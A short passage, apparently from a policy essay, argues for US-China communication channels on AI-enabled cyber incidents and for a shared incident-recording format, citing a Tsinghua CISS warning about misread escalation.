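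People on both sides see the need for such calls. A text published by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a rival could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. Recording incidents in the same format would also give the two governments some of the data that a shared model needs, such as how often an intrusion spreads beyond its target, and they could start without handing over maps of their grids.
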